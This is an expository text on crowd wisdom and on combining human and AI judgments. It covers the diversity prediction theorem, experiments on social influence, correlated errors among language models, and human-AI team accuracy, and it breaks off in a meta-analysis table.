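When there are more than two options, a crowd can choose correctly even if fewer than half of its members do, because the right answer only needs more votes than any other option.

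### The diversity prediction theorem

For numerical guesses, the corresponding result is the diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page presented in his book *The Difference* (2007). Call a person's guess x, the mean of all the guesses m and the truth t. Each person's error has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

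Now average this over everyone in the crowd. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean exactly cancel the distances below it. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the guesses, and (m − t)² is the crowd's squared error. Rearranging gives

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses.

Three people might guess 70, 100 and 145 when the truth is 100. Their mean is 105.

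| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the mean (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 145 | 2,025 | 1,600 |
| Average | 975 | 950 |

The crowd's squared error is 975 − 950 = 25, which is the square of the 5 by which the mean misses the truth.

The theorem holds without any assumptions about independence or competence, because it is only arithmetic. Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors. This doesn't guarantee strong synergy, because an individual member can still beat the crowd, as the person who guessed 100 did here.

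Variety helps a crowd when people are wrong in opposite directions. A wild guess adds at least as much individual error as variety unless it happens to offset the errors of the others. For example, if the third person guesses 175 instead of 145, the variance rises from 950 to 1,950, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 975 to 2,175, so the crowd's squared error increases from 25 to 225.

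### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

The theorem describes guesses that people have already made. Predicting how much a larger crowd would help also requires knowing the correlation r between the judges' errors.

Assume that each judge's errors average zero over many questions and have variance s², and that the errors of every pair of judges correlate at r. The sum of n judges' errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

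s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of k fully independent judges would have variance s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten judges count as about 5.3 independent ones when the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1, but only 1.8 when r is 0.5. Adding more judges has limited benefit because, for positive r, the equivalent number of independent judges, k, can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth slightly less than two independent ones. When errors are negatively correlated, k is larger than the actual number of judges, so two judges whose errors correlate at −0.5 are worth four independent ones.

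Judges make correlated errors when they rely on the same textbook, newspaper or AI. They can also share a bias, such as a tendency to guess too low, which averaging can't remove. If k judges share a bias b and their errors otherwise vary independently with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their mean is b² + s²/k. Adding judges shrinks only the second term.

### When people see each other's guesses

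People who talk to each other or see each other's answers no longer judge independently, so a natural recommendation is to keep them apart. The best-known experimental support comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). They recruited 144 students in Zurich and seated them in separate cubicles, in 12 sessions of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, giving five successive estimates for each. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they had no financial reason to conform.

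Each group answered two of the questions with no information about one another's estimates. For another two, the students saw the group's average after each round. For the remaining two, they saw all 12 individual estimates from every earlier round. The researchers rotated the questions among these conditions, which gave them 24 sets of group answers for each. They also asked the students to rate their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and last estimates.

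Before studying social influence, Lorenz and colleagues had to choose how to combine the estimates, and the usual average was inaccurate. The table shows the results for four of the six questions, using everyone's first estimates.

| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
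| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

Most people guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high, which raised the arithmetic mean. That mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21% of cases. The diversity prediction theorem still held, because the few very high guesses also made the average squared error very large. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, so a guess ten times too high cancels out one ten times too low. It was closer to the truth than the individual's estimate in 77% of cases. The researchers therefore used it to measure the crowd's error.

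When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates converged strongly. The crowd's error fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the range of estimates. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, so the best possible score for 12 people was 6. Social influence reduced this score by about 1. The students nevertheless became significantly more confident than they did without social information.

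Farrell (2011) objected that the students' individual estimates had improved. The original team agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) and pointed out that the diversity prediction theorem requires this. If the crowd's error stays the same and the variance falls, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. For example, if the three guesses of 70, 100 and 145 all move the same fraction of the way towards their mean of 105, the average individual error falls but the crowd's error doesn't change.

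| | Original guesses | Halfway to the mean | Nine tenths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70, 100, 145 | 87.5, 102.5, 125 | 101.5, 104.5, 109 |
| Average individual squared error | 975 | 262.5 | 34.5 |
| Variance | 950 | 237.5 | 9.5 |
| Crowd's squared error | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Truth (100) within the range? | Yes | Yes | No |

The typical member gets much closer to the truth, but the crowd's combined guess gets no closer. Someone who saw only the last three guesses would probably think they came from three experts who closely agreed, and would rule out the right answer. Rauhut and colleagues call this "collective tunnel vision".

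The students rated their confidence in their own estimates, which had become more accurate on average, so some increase in confidence was reasonable. An overconfidence gap can't be calculated from the data, because a rating of 4 out of 6 isn't a probability. But neither the rise in confidence nor the narrower range is evidence that the group's combined answer had improved.

### Who has the most influence

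In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), social influence improved the combined answer. The experiment had 1,360 participants. In each of 13 trials, the researchers put 40 people into a decentralized network, where each person had four neighbours, and another 40 into a star-shaped one, where one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone else. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

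The participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They first answered on their own, then twice saw the average of their neighbours' answers and revised their own. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

In the decentralized networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, much as Lorenz and colleagues would have expected. The average individual's error fell by 23%. But the error of the group's mean also fell, by about 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 trials. In the control groups, the error of the mean and median did not change significantly, so a second look at the pictures does not explain the improvement.

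Becker (2018), in a dissertation of the same title, explains the gain with a standard model of social influence, in which a person's new guess is a weighted average of their old guess and their neighbours' average:

new guess = a × own guess + (1 − a) × neighbours' average.

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much people rely on their own guess rather than the average of the others' guesses. If the people who guessed 70, 100 and 145 all see each other's guesses and use a = 0.5, their new guesses are 96.25, 103.75 and 115, and the mean is still 105. The mean becomes more accurate when the people who know more change their guesses less. For example, if the person who guessed 100 sticks to it, the mean falls to 103.75, which is closer to the truth.

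The participants did behave this way. People with larger initial errors revised their answers more, with a correlation of 0.25 after the researchers adjusted for how far each person's initial answer was from their neighbours' answers. Decentralized groups in which this tendency was stronger also improved more. Madirolas and de Polavieja had already proposed using such differences between people by giving more weight to those who resist social influence.

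In the star networks, the 39 people on the outside saw only the central person's answer. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's guess was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. Across all trials, the star networks produced no reliable improvement, although their members converged about as much as those in the decentralized networks. A team therefore couldn't have told from its members' growing agreement which kind of influence it was under.

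### Small groups that debate

The participants in both of these experiments exchanged numbers without reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when people can argue. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

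The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial guesses. But one group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' initial guesses, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of their ten members' initial guesses.

This combination of results makes sense if debate reduces bias but leaves each group's answer quite variable. In an invented example, individual guesses are 10 too high on average, with a variance of 400, and group answers are 4 too high on average, with a variance of 160. The expected squared error of an average of independent answers is the squared bias plus the variance of a single answer divided by the number of answers.

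| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance of the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 individuals | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 1 group of five | 16 | 160 | 176 |
| 1,400 individuals | 100 | 0.3 | 100.3 |
| 4 groups of five | 16 | 40 | 56 |

The average of the 1,400 individual guesses has almost no variance left to remove, so adding more people would barely improve it. The average of the four groups' answers is more accurate because those answers are less biased. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers had less bias than the averages of their members' initial guesses.

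Debate also reduced the variety of opinion inside each group but increased it between groups. As a result, averaging revised guesses from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from people who had debated together. The average of five revised guesses, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every initial guess in the auditorium.

Having a second try doesn't explain the improvement, because averaging the revised answers reduced error by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. The real groups also did better than all seven simple methods that the researchers simulated for combining members' numbers, including taking the median, ignoring extreme guesses and following the most confident person. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments as the biggest contributor to their agreements,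 at an average of 7.7 out of 10. Four of these new groups again beat the whole auditorium.

A 2025 follow-up by Barrera-Lemarchand, Navajas and others, which Stafford lists in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, attributes the gains to groups breaking a problem into parts. A group could estimate the number of goals in a tournament, for example, by multiplying its estimates of the number of matches and the goals per match.

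The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because it comes from only four questions, and about 70% of the groups had incomplete data. The large crowd's answer was a mean, calculated after removing extreme outliers. Its median might have been harder to beat, although taking the median within each group did not match the results of debate.

### Why the experiments reached different conclusions

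In all three experiments, social influence reduced variety among the people who influenced each other. By the diversity prediction theorem, a crowd still becomes more accurate if its average individual squared error falls by more than its variance does. Independence therefore helps by protecting variety, but it is not essential, because people can learn enough from each other to make up for the variety they lose.

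| Experiment | What people saw or did | Conditions it mainly tests | Effect on the combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Saw the average of 12 estimates, or all 12 | Independence and variety | No significant change |
| Becker and colleagues, decentralized | Saw the average of four neighbours | Independence, when competent people move less | Error of the mean about 10% lower |
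| Becker and colleagues, star | Saw one person's answer | The combining rule, when one person has extra weight | Depended on that person |
| Navajas and colleagues | Debated in groups of five | Competence within groups, independence and variety between them | 49% less error from four groups than from 1,400 individuals |

Lorenz and Becker disagree less than their titles suggest. Centralization can't explain the difference between the two studies, although Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls it the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. The Zurich students who saw their group's average had each contributed equally to it, so their network was decentralized too. Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he found. That is plausible, since the Zurich crowds did improve slightly.

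The type of question probably also matters. In Becker and colleagues' results, the error of the mean fell by an average of 0.10 standard deviations in the seven trials that asked for percentages, and it fell in all seven. In the six trials that asked for counts or totals, it fell by only about 0.04, and two trials accounted for nearly all of that. Counts have no upper limit, so a few people make enormous guesses, as happened with the Zurich questions. The two kinds of trial also differed in how participants were recruited, so this comparison is only suggestive.

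Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested this idea on data from four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in total. They model a group's final answer as

w × one person's guess + (1 − w) × the mean of all the guesses,

where w is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if one person decides everything. For each task, they also measured whether a curve with a long upper tail fitted the initial guesses better than a symmetrical bell curve. When the bell curve fitted better, groups made smaller errors with decentralized influence. When the long-tailed curve fitted better, groups made smaller errors with centralized influence.

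Giving extra weight to a randomly chosen person can bring a crowd's estimate closer to the truth. For example, if the true value is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 1,100, the mean is 200. Giving one randomly chosen guess a third of the weight and the mean the rest changes the answer to about 167 nine times out of ten. One time in ten, the wild guess is chosen and the answer is 500.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure of error. Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical analysis measures how often one answer is closer to the truth than the other, and the centralized answer is closer than the plain mean 90% of the time. But its average squared error is twice as large (20,000 against 10,000). A team that needs to avoid occasional large errors should prefer equal influence even here. The researchers acknowledge that the best structure depends on the measure, though they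 found the same pattern in the size of the errors when they reanalyzed the experiments.

Taking the median of the ten guesses instead of the mean would avoid the problem in this example, because the median is exactly 100. Some of the apparent benefit of centralized influence may therefore come from the weakness of the arithmetic mean.

Another risk of showing people a running total of others' answers is that a mistake by the first few can spread to everyone who follows. In one part of their experiment, Simoiu and colleagues showed people the crowd's answer so far before they gave their own, and the crowd did worse than when people saw nothing. Showing the three most recent answers, or three of the most confident ones, made little difference.

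A group can see how its initial guesses are distributed before anyone knows the right answer. It can therefore collect guesses privately first, check whether a few are far larger than the rest, and use the median or geometric mean if they are. If the group then discusses the question, it can later use the private guesses to check whether the discussion made its answer more accurate or only increased agreement among its members.

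## Combining separate human and AI judgments

A human and an AI can keep their judgments independent by answering separately and using a rule to determine the final answer. Two judges who disagree have no majority, so the rule must specify whose answer to use.

### Where the two are right and wrong

In a hypothetical set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, a human and an AI are both right on 62% of the questions. Only the human is right on 8%, only the AI on 18%, and neither on 12%. The human therefore scores 70% and the AI 80%.

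On 62% of questions, the human and the AI are both right. On another 26%, they disagree and only one of them is right. Tossing a coin would settle half of these disagreements correctly, for a score of 62 + 13 = 75%, the average of the two individual scores. Always picking the right answer would give 88%. Always following the AI settles 18 of every 26 disagreements correctly, or 69%, for a score of 80%, so a rule has to do better than that to achieve synergy. A rule that picks the right side 60% of the time does better than chance, but the team scores only about 78%, which is worse than the AI alone.

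The room for improvement depends on error correlation. If the human's error rate is e, the AI's is f and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share both get wrong = ef + ρ√(e(1 − e)f(1 − f)).

When the two scores are 70% and 80%, the probability that both judgments are wrong is 0.06 + 0.183ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This probability is 0.12 when ρ is 0.33. The next table keeps the scores fixed and changes only the correlation.

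| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Invented case (ρ = 0.33) | Greatest overlap (ρ = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 62% | 70% |
| Only human right | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Only AI right | 24% | 18% | 10% |
| Neither right | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Coin toss on disagreements | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect selection | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Needed to beat the AI | over 24 of 38 | over 18 of 26 | impossible |

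The correlation can't exceed 0.76 for this pair, because the human makes more errors than the AI, so some of the human's errors must be on questions the AI gets right. With more than two possible answers, the human and the AI can also disagree when both are wrong, and choosing between their answers can't produce the right one.

### Using confidence to choose

Suppose the AI is very confident in 16 of the 26 disagreements and hesitant in the other 10. If the human is right in 2 of the 16 and 6 of the 10, the rule should follow the AI when it is confident and the human when it is not. The team then gets 14 + 6 = 20 disagreements right and scores 82%. But if the human is right in 4 of the 16 and 4 of the 10, the AI is the better choice in both groups, so knowing its confidence doesn't help. A clue is useful only if it identifies some disagreements where the human is more likely to be right than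 the AI.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combines human and machine judgments about what an image shows. It assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every possible label, that the right label tends to have a higher score than the wrong ones, and that the human's and the machine's scores for the same label are correlated. The machine reports a probability for every label, while the human reports only one label and a confidence of low, medium or high. From images with known labels, the model estimates how well each judge separates right labels from wrong ones, how strongly their scores are correlated, and how people turn scores into confidence ratings. It then calculates the probability of each label for a new image. If the machine gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 45%, a highly confident human vote for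 "dog" will probably make "dog" the most probable label.

The researchers took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of noise, which made 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people and ran five image-recognition networks on the same images. The correlation between hidden scores was about 0.4 for a human and a machine, and about 0.7 for two humans or two machines. (These are correlations between scores, not errors, so the 0.4 is not comparable with the 0.33 in the invented case.)

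Including confidence improved accuracy most when the images were hard. At the highest noise level, human-machine pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model that combined their judgments used only their chosen labels, and 72.2% when it also used both sides' confidence. At the lowest noise level, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.7%. The machine's confidence helped more than the human's, probably because it covered all 16 labels.

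Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a human-machine pair that beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This is different from synergy, which requires beating the better partner alone. Their formula for a pair's accuracy can test for synergy too. Let h and m be the strengths of the human's and the machine's evidence, on a scale where 0.52 corresponds to 70% accuracy on two-option questions and 0.84 to 80%. The strength r of the ideal combination is given by

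r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is now the correlation between hidden scores. For an AI with 80% accuracy, this works out as follows.

| Correlation between hidden scores | With a 70% human | With an 80% human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| 0.54 | 80.1% | 83.1% |

A hidden correlation of 0.54 reproduces the invented case, in which both judges are wrong on 12% of the questions. Perfect selection would add 8 points to the AI's score, but using confidence ideally adds only 0.1, because the human's evidence mostly repeats stronger evidence the AI has. A human as accurate as the AI would add 3 points. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found complementarity in their data only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow band. Real confidence can be more informative than this model allows, for example if a radiologist remembers the patient's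 earlier scan and knows that the AI never saw it.

The model also needs past cases with known answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the theory treats the model's parameters as known and argues that uncertainty about them makes gains harder to achieve.

Good calibration cannot replace such past cases. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that, on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it almost always defers to the same judge.

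Following whoever is more confident can make a team less accurate than either member alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a human is 70% confident in every answer, and an AI is 80% confident in half of its answers and 60% confident in the rest. Both are calibrated, so both score 70% overall. But the human happens to be right on all the questions where the AI is 80% confident, and on only 40% of the others. The team uses the AI's answers on the first half and scores 80%, then uses the human's answers on the second half and scores 40%, for a total of 60%. Peng and colleagues identify one safe way to collaborate, in which one judge overrules the other only to correct obvious errors.

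### Is there a correlation above which no rule can help?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that there is. They give a formula for the error correlation at or above which no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better partner. For accuracies a (the lower) and b (the higher), it is

threshold ≈ (1 − b)(a − b + ab) / ((1 − a)(1 − b)).

In the invented case, the threshold is 0.20 × 0.46 / 0.06 = 1.53. No correlation can exceed 1, and this pair's cannot exceed 0.76, so the threshold excludes no possible correlation.

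Guo and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation for judges close to chance, where it gives a threshold of 0.5. For two equally accurate judges, the threshold exceeds 1 once their accuracy is above about 62%. But in the paper's plain-language explanation, they apply the formula to two judges with 80% accuracy and report a threshold of 0.8, when the formula gives 3.2. They also say that nearly perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors, but the formula's threshold rises with accuracy.

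A second formula, for the best accuracy a team can reach, has the more basic problem of setting that limit too high. It gives about 92.5% for the invented case, although no rule that picks one of the two answers can score above 88%. It also fails near chance, predicting a team accuracy of 75% for two judges who each answer by tossing their own coin.

The impossibility result does not hold either. Guo and colleagues, like Steyvers and colleagues, assume bell-shaped evidence. For two equally accurate judges, the expression for r above simplifies to h√(2/(1 + ρ)), which is greater than h whenever ρ is below 1. Such a pair can always gain from sharing confidence, though the gain becomes tiny as the correlation approaches 1.

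The valid part of Guo and colleagues' argument is mostly the arithmetic of the two-by-two table. They calculate how often both judges are wrong and how often the judges disagree, and they show that settling disagreements by coin toss gives the average of the two accuracies. Their proof also contains the correct test for synergy, which is that the rule must settle more disagreements correctly than the better partner would (18 of 26 here).

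The paper also reports an average gain of 4.2 points for image-classification pairs below the threshold and 0.3 points for pairs above it. The link between lower correlation and larger gains is plausible and agrees with the earlier model. The exact figures need rechecking, because the paper counts 4,000 human-AI pairs, but the dataset's 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900.

### Physicians and language models

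Medical diagnosis is a harder test because there are thousands of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had given 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. About 59% of the physicians were residents, who are still in training, and 37% were fully qualified attending physicians. The researchers asked five LLMs (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. All five models are far behind those of late 2026.

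Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then got 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by the weight of the physician or LLM that wrote the list. The diagnosis with the highest total came first in the combined list. For example, suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and an LLM with a weight of 1.5 lists heart failure and then asthma. Heart failure gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1 and asthma gets 0.75.

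The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Every member started with a weight of 1. After each case, the weight of each member who was right increased by the fraction of the group that was wrong, so a correct answer counted for more when fewer members gave it. Each LLM had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The learned weights worked better than equal weights in most comparisons, but mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and individual LLMs even with equal weights.

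Adding a single physician improved every LLM, with the weakest model gaining the most and the strongest the least. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The five LLMs combined did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had solved, but adding physicians still improved the combined result.

The overlap between the physicians' and LLMs' lists limits these gains. The LLM with the fewest misses omitted the right diagnosis in 34% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in about 30% of those cases. Merging the two lists perfectly could therefore raise the share of cases with the right diagnosis from 66% to about 76%. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, perhaps partly because they could stop after one diagnosis while the LLMs had to give five.

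When both members of a pair were wrong, two LLMs were also much more likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than a physician and an LLM were. Differing mistakes matter a great deal under a points system, because they split the points, while the right diagnosis gets points from several lists.

Zöller and colleagues think the gains they found are probably an upper bound for real clinics, because editors may have chosen cases for their educational interest and left out routine ones. A more accurate LLM would also miss fewer diagnoses that physicians could supply.

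### When AI models share mistakes

If a second opinion helps because it errs differently, another AI model may be a poor substitute for a physician, since models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

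Some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, so models would be expected to share more wrong answers than if they chose at random. But more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for developer and other shared features. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Two 2026 papers also found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate and on choosing the more plausible explanation of events. On the main dataset, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent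 ones.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence relations, first dataset, 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second dataset, 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Plausible explanations, 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Choosing the best model requires some questions with known answers, but usually not many when the gap is six points. Giving better judges more weight did little to improve the results of Kohli's panels. All nine models agreed on about a third of the items in the main dataset, and they were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. However, the correct answers in Kohli's data were the majority views of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

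The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from other research, so the gap between humans and models is less certain than the correlation between the models.

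Using models from different developers helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on the same claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method of reading the judgments, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

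How often two models are both wrong depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, are both wrong on 9.8% of questions. Replacing one with a model that is wrong 27% of the time raises this to 10.0%, even if the correlation drops to 0.26, because the new model's extra errors offset the lower correlation.

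*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied panels of models with less varied panels that were equally capable. The varied panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but most of the reductions were small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on a broad test of academic knowledge. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on a very hard exam, where the varied panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer right answers.

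For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so perfect selection among their answers would have been far better than voting. But some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that no selection rule could have picked out. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice question that all of them got wrong. When the same hard science questions required a written answer, there were some that no model answered correctly, and neither voting nor selection can fix that.

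Adding AI votes can still help when the result is a list rather than a single answer. In the diagnosis study, the five LLMs combined were more likely than any one of them to have the right diagnosis in the top five, but they only matched the best model on the first-ranked diagnosis.

### What humans can add as AI improves

Two studies combined human judgments with those of AI that was more accurate than the humans. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as detecting skin cancer and faked videos. Under its rule, an answer is accepted if a human and an AI reach it separately, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with majority votes of three to five laypeople on academic questions, fact-finding, long texts and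 detecting deception. The next table gives approximate figures for both studies, with the diagnosis study for comparison.

| | Both right | Only human side | Only AI | Neither | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zöller, one physician and best LLM | 41% | 10% | 25% | 24% | 0.3 |
| Zöller, five physicians and best LLM | 59% | 19% | 7% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Berger, one human and AI | 56% | 13% | 21% | 10% | 0.15 |
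| Xu, majority of laypeople and AI | 41% | 9% | 28% | 22% | 0.3 |

In the diagnosis rows, "right" means that the correct diagnosis was on the list. Human and AI errors are positively correlated in every row, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. Five physicians together did better than the best LLM, so a group of human experts can still be stronger than the AI.

In Berger and colleagues' data, the second human sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. This settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, the same share as always following the AI, so overall accuracy was about 77%, about the same as the AI alone. The method was 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed a second human in about a third of cases.

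Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide when to follow the humans instead of the AI. The best rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Always choosing the right answer when either the humans or the AI had it would have scored about 78%. The humans did worse than the AI even on the questions where the AI was least confident, so low AI confidence alone was not a good reason to follow the humans.

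The task gets harder as the AI improves. In the next table, the human is right 70% of the time and makes errors that are assumed to be independent of the AI's, which is optimistic given the correlations above.

| AI accuracy | Only human right | Only AI right | Disagreements a rule must settle correctly to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 24% | over 63% |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | over 79% |
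| 95% | 3.5% | 28.5% | over 89% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 29.7% | over 98% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the possible gain from combining its judgments with a human's shrinks. The two still disagree about 30% of the time because the human keeps making mistakes that the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a corresponding result for human skill, in which an expert gains less than a novice from the same AI. Xu and colleagues left one dataset of factual questions out of the combination experiments because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of it correctly, which left little room for improvement.

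Separate human answers to every question can therefore do little to improve on those of a nearly perfect AI. People can still help if they have information that the AI lacks, or if they can recognize a particular kind of AI error, the exception that Peng and colleagues identified. Xu and colleagues found a possible example in the Hidden Agenda deception dataset, where laypeople scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%. The people were better at spotting attempts at manipulation, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. But across the deception datasets, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a rule for when to follow the people would have to use something else, such as the type of threat.

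## Whether people working with an AI beat the better of the two

A person usually sees the AI's output and makes the final decision, so the result also depends on how well that person uses it. When a rule combines separate answers, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of experiments in which a person mostly made the final decision. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 74 of the 5,126 papers they found met their criteria, which included reporting the performance of humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions, and supplied 370 effect sizes.

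### Hedges' g

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the percentage of images classified correctly or a quality rating out of seven. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (combination's average − baseline's average) / s.

Here, s is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, and J is a correction for small samples that is usually close to 1 (about 0.99 with 100 participants). A negative g means that the combination did worse than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

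In one of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), g would be about −0.4 against the AI and about 1.4 against people alone.

The same difference in percentage points can give different values of g, because s depends on the length of the test as well as on how much people differ. The experiments scored people on anywhere from 15 to 500 images. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 15 images, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 13 points, so a 4-point loss gives a g of −0.3. On 500 images, the standard deviation is only about 5.4 points, so the same loss gives a g of −0.7.

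### Results against each baseline

| | Effect sizes | g against the better of the two | g against humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
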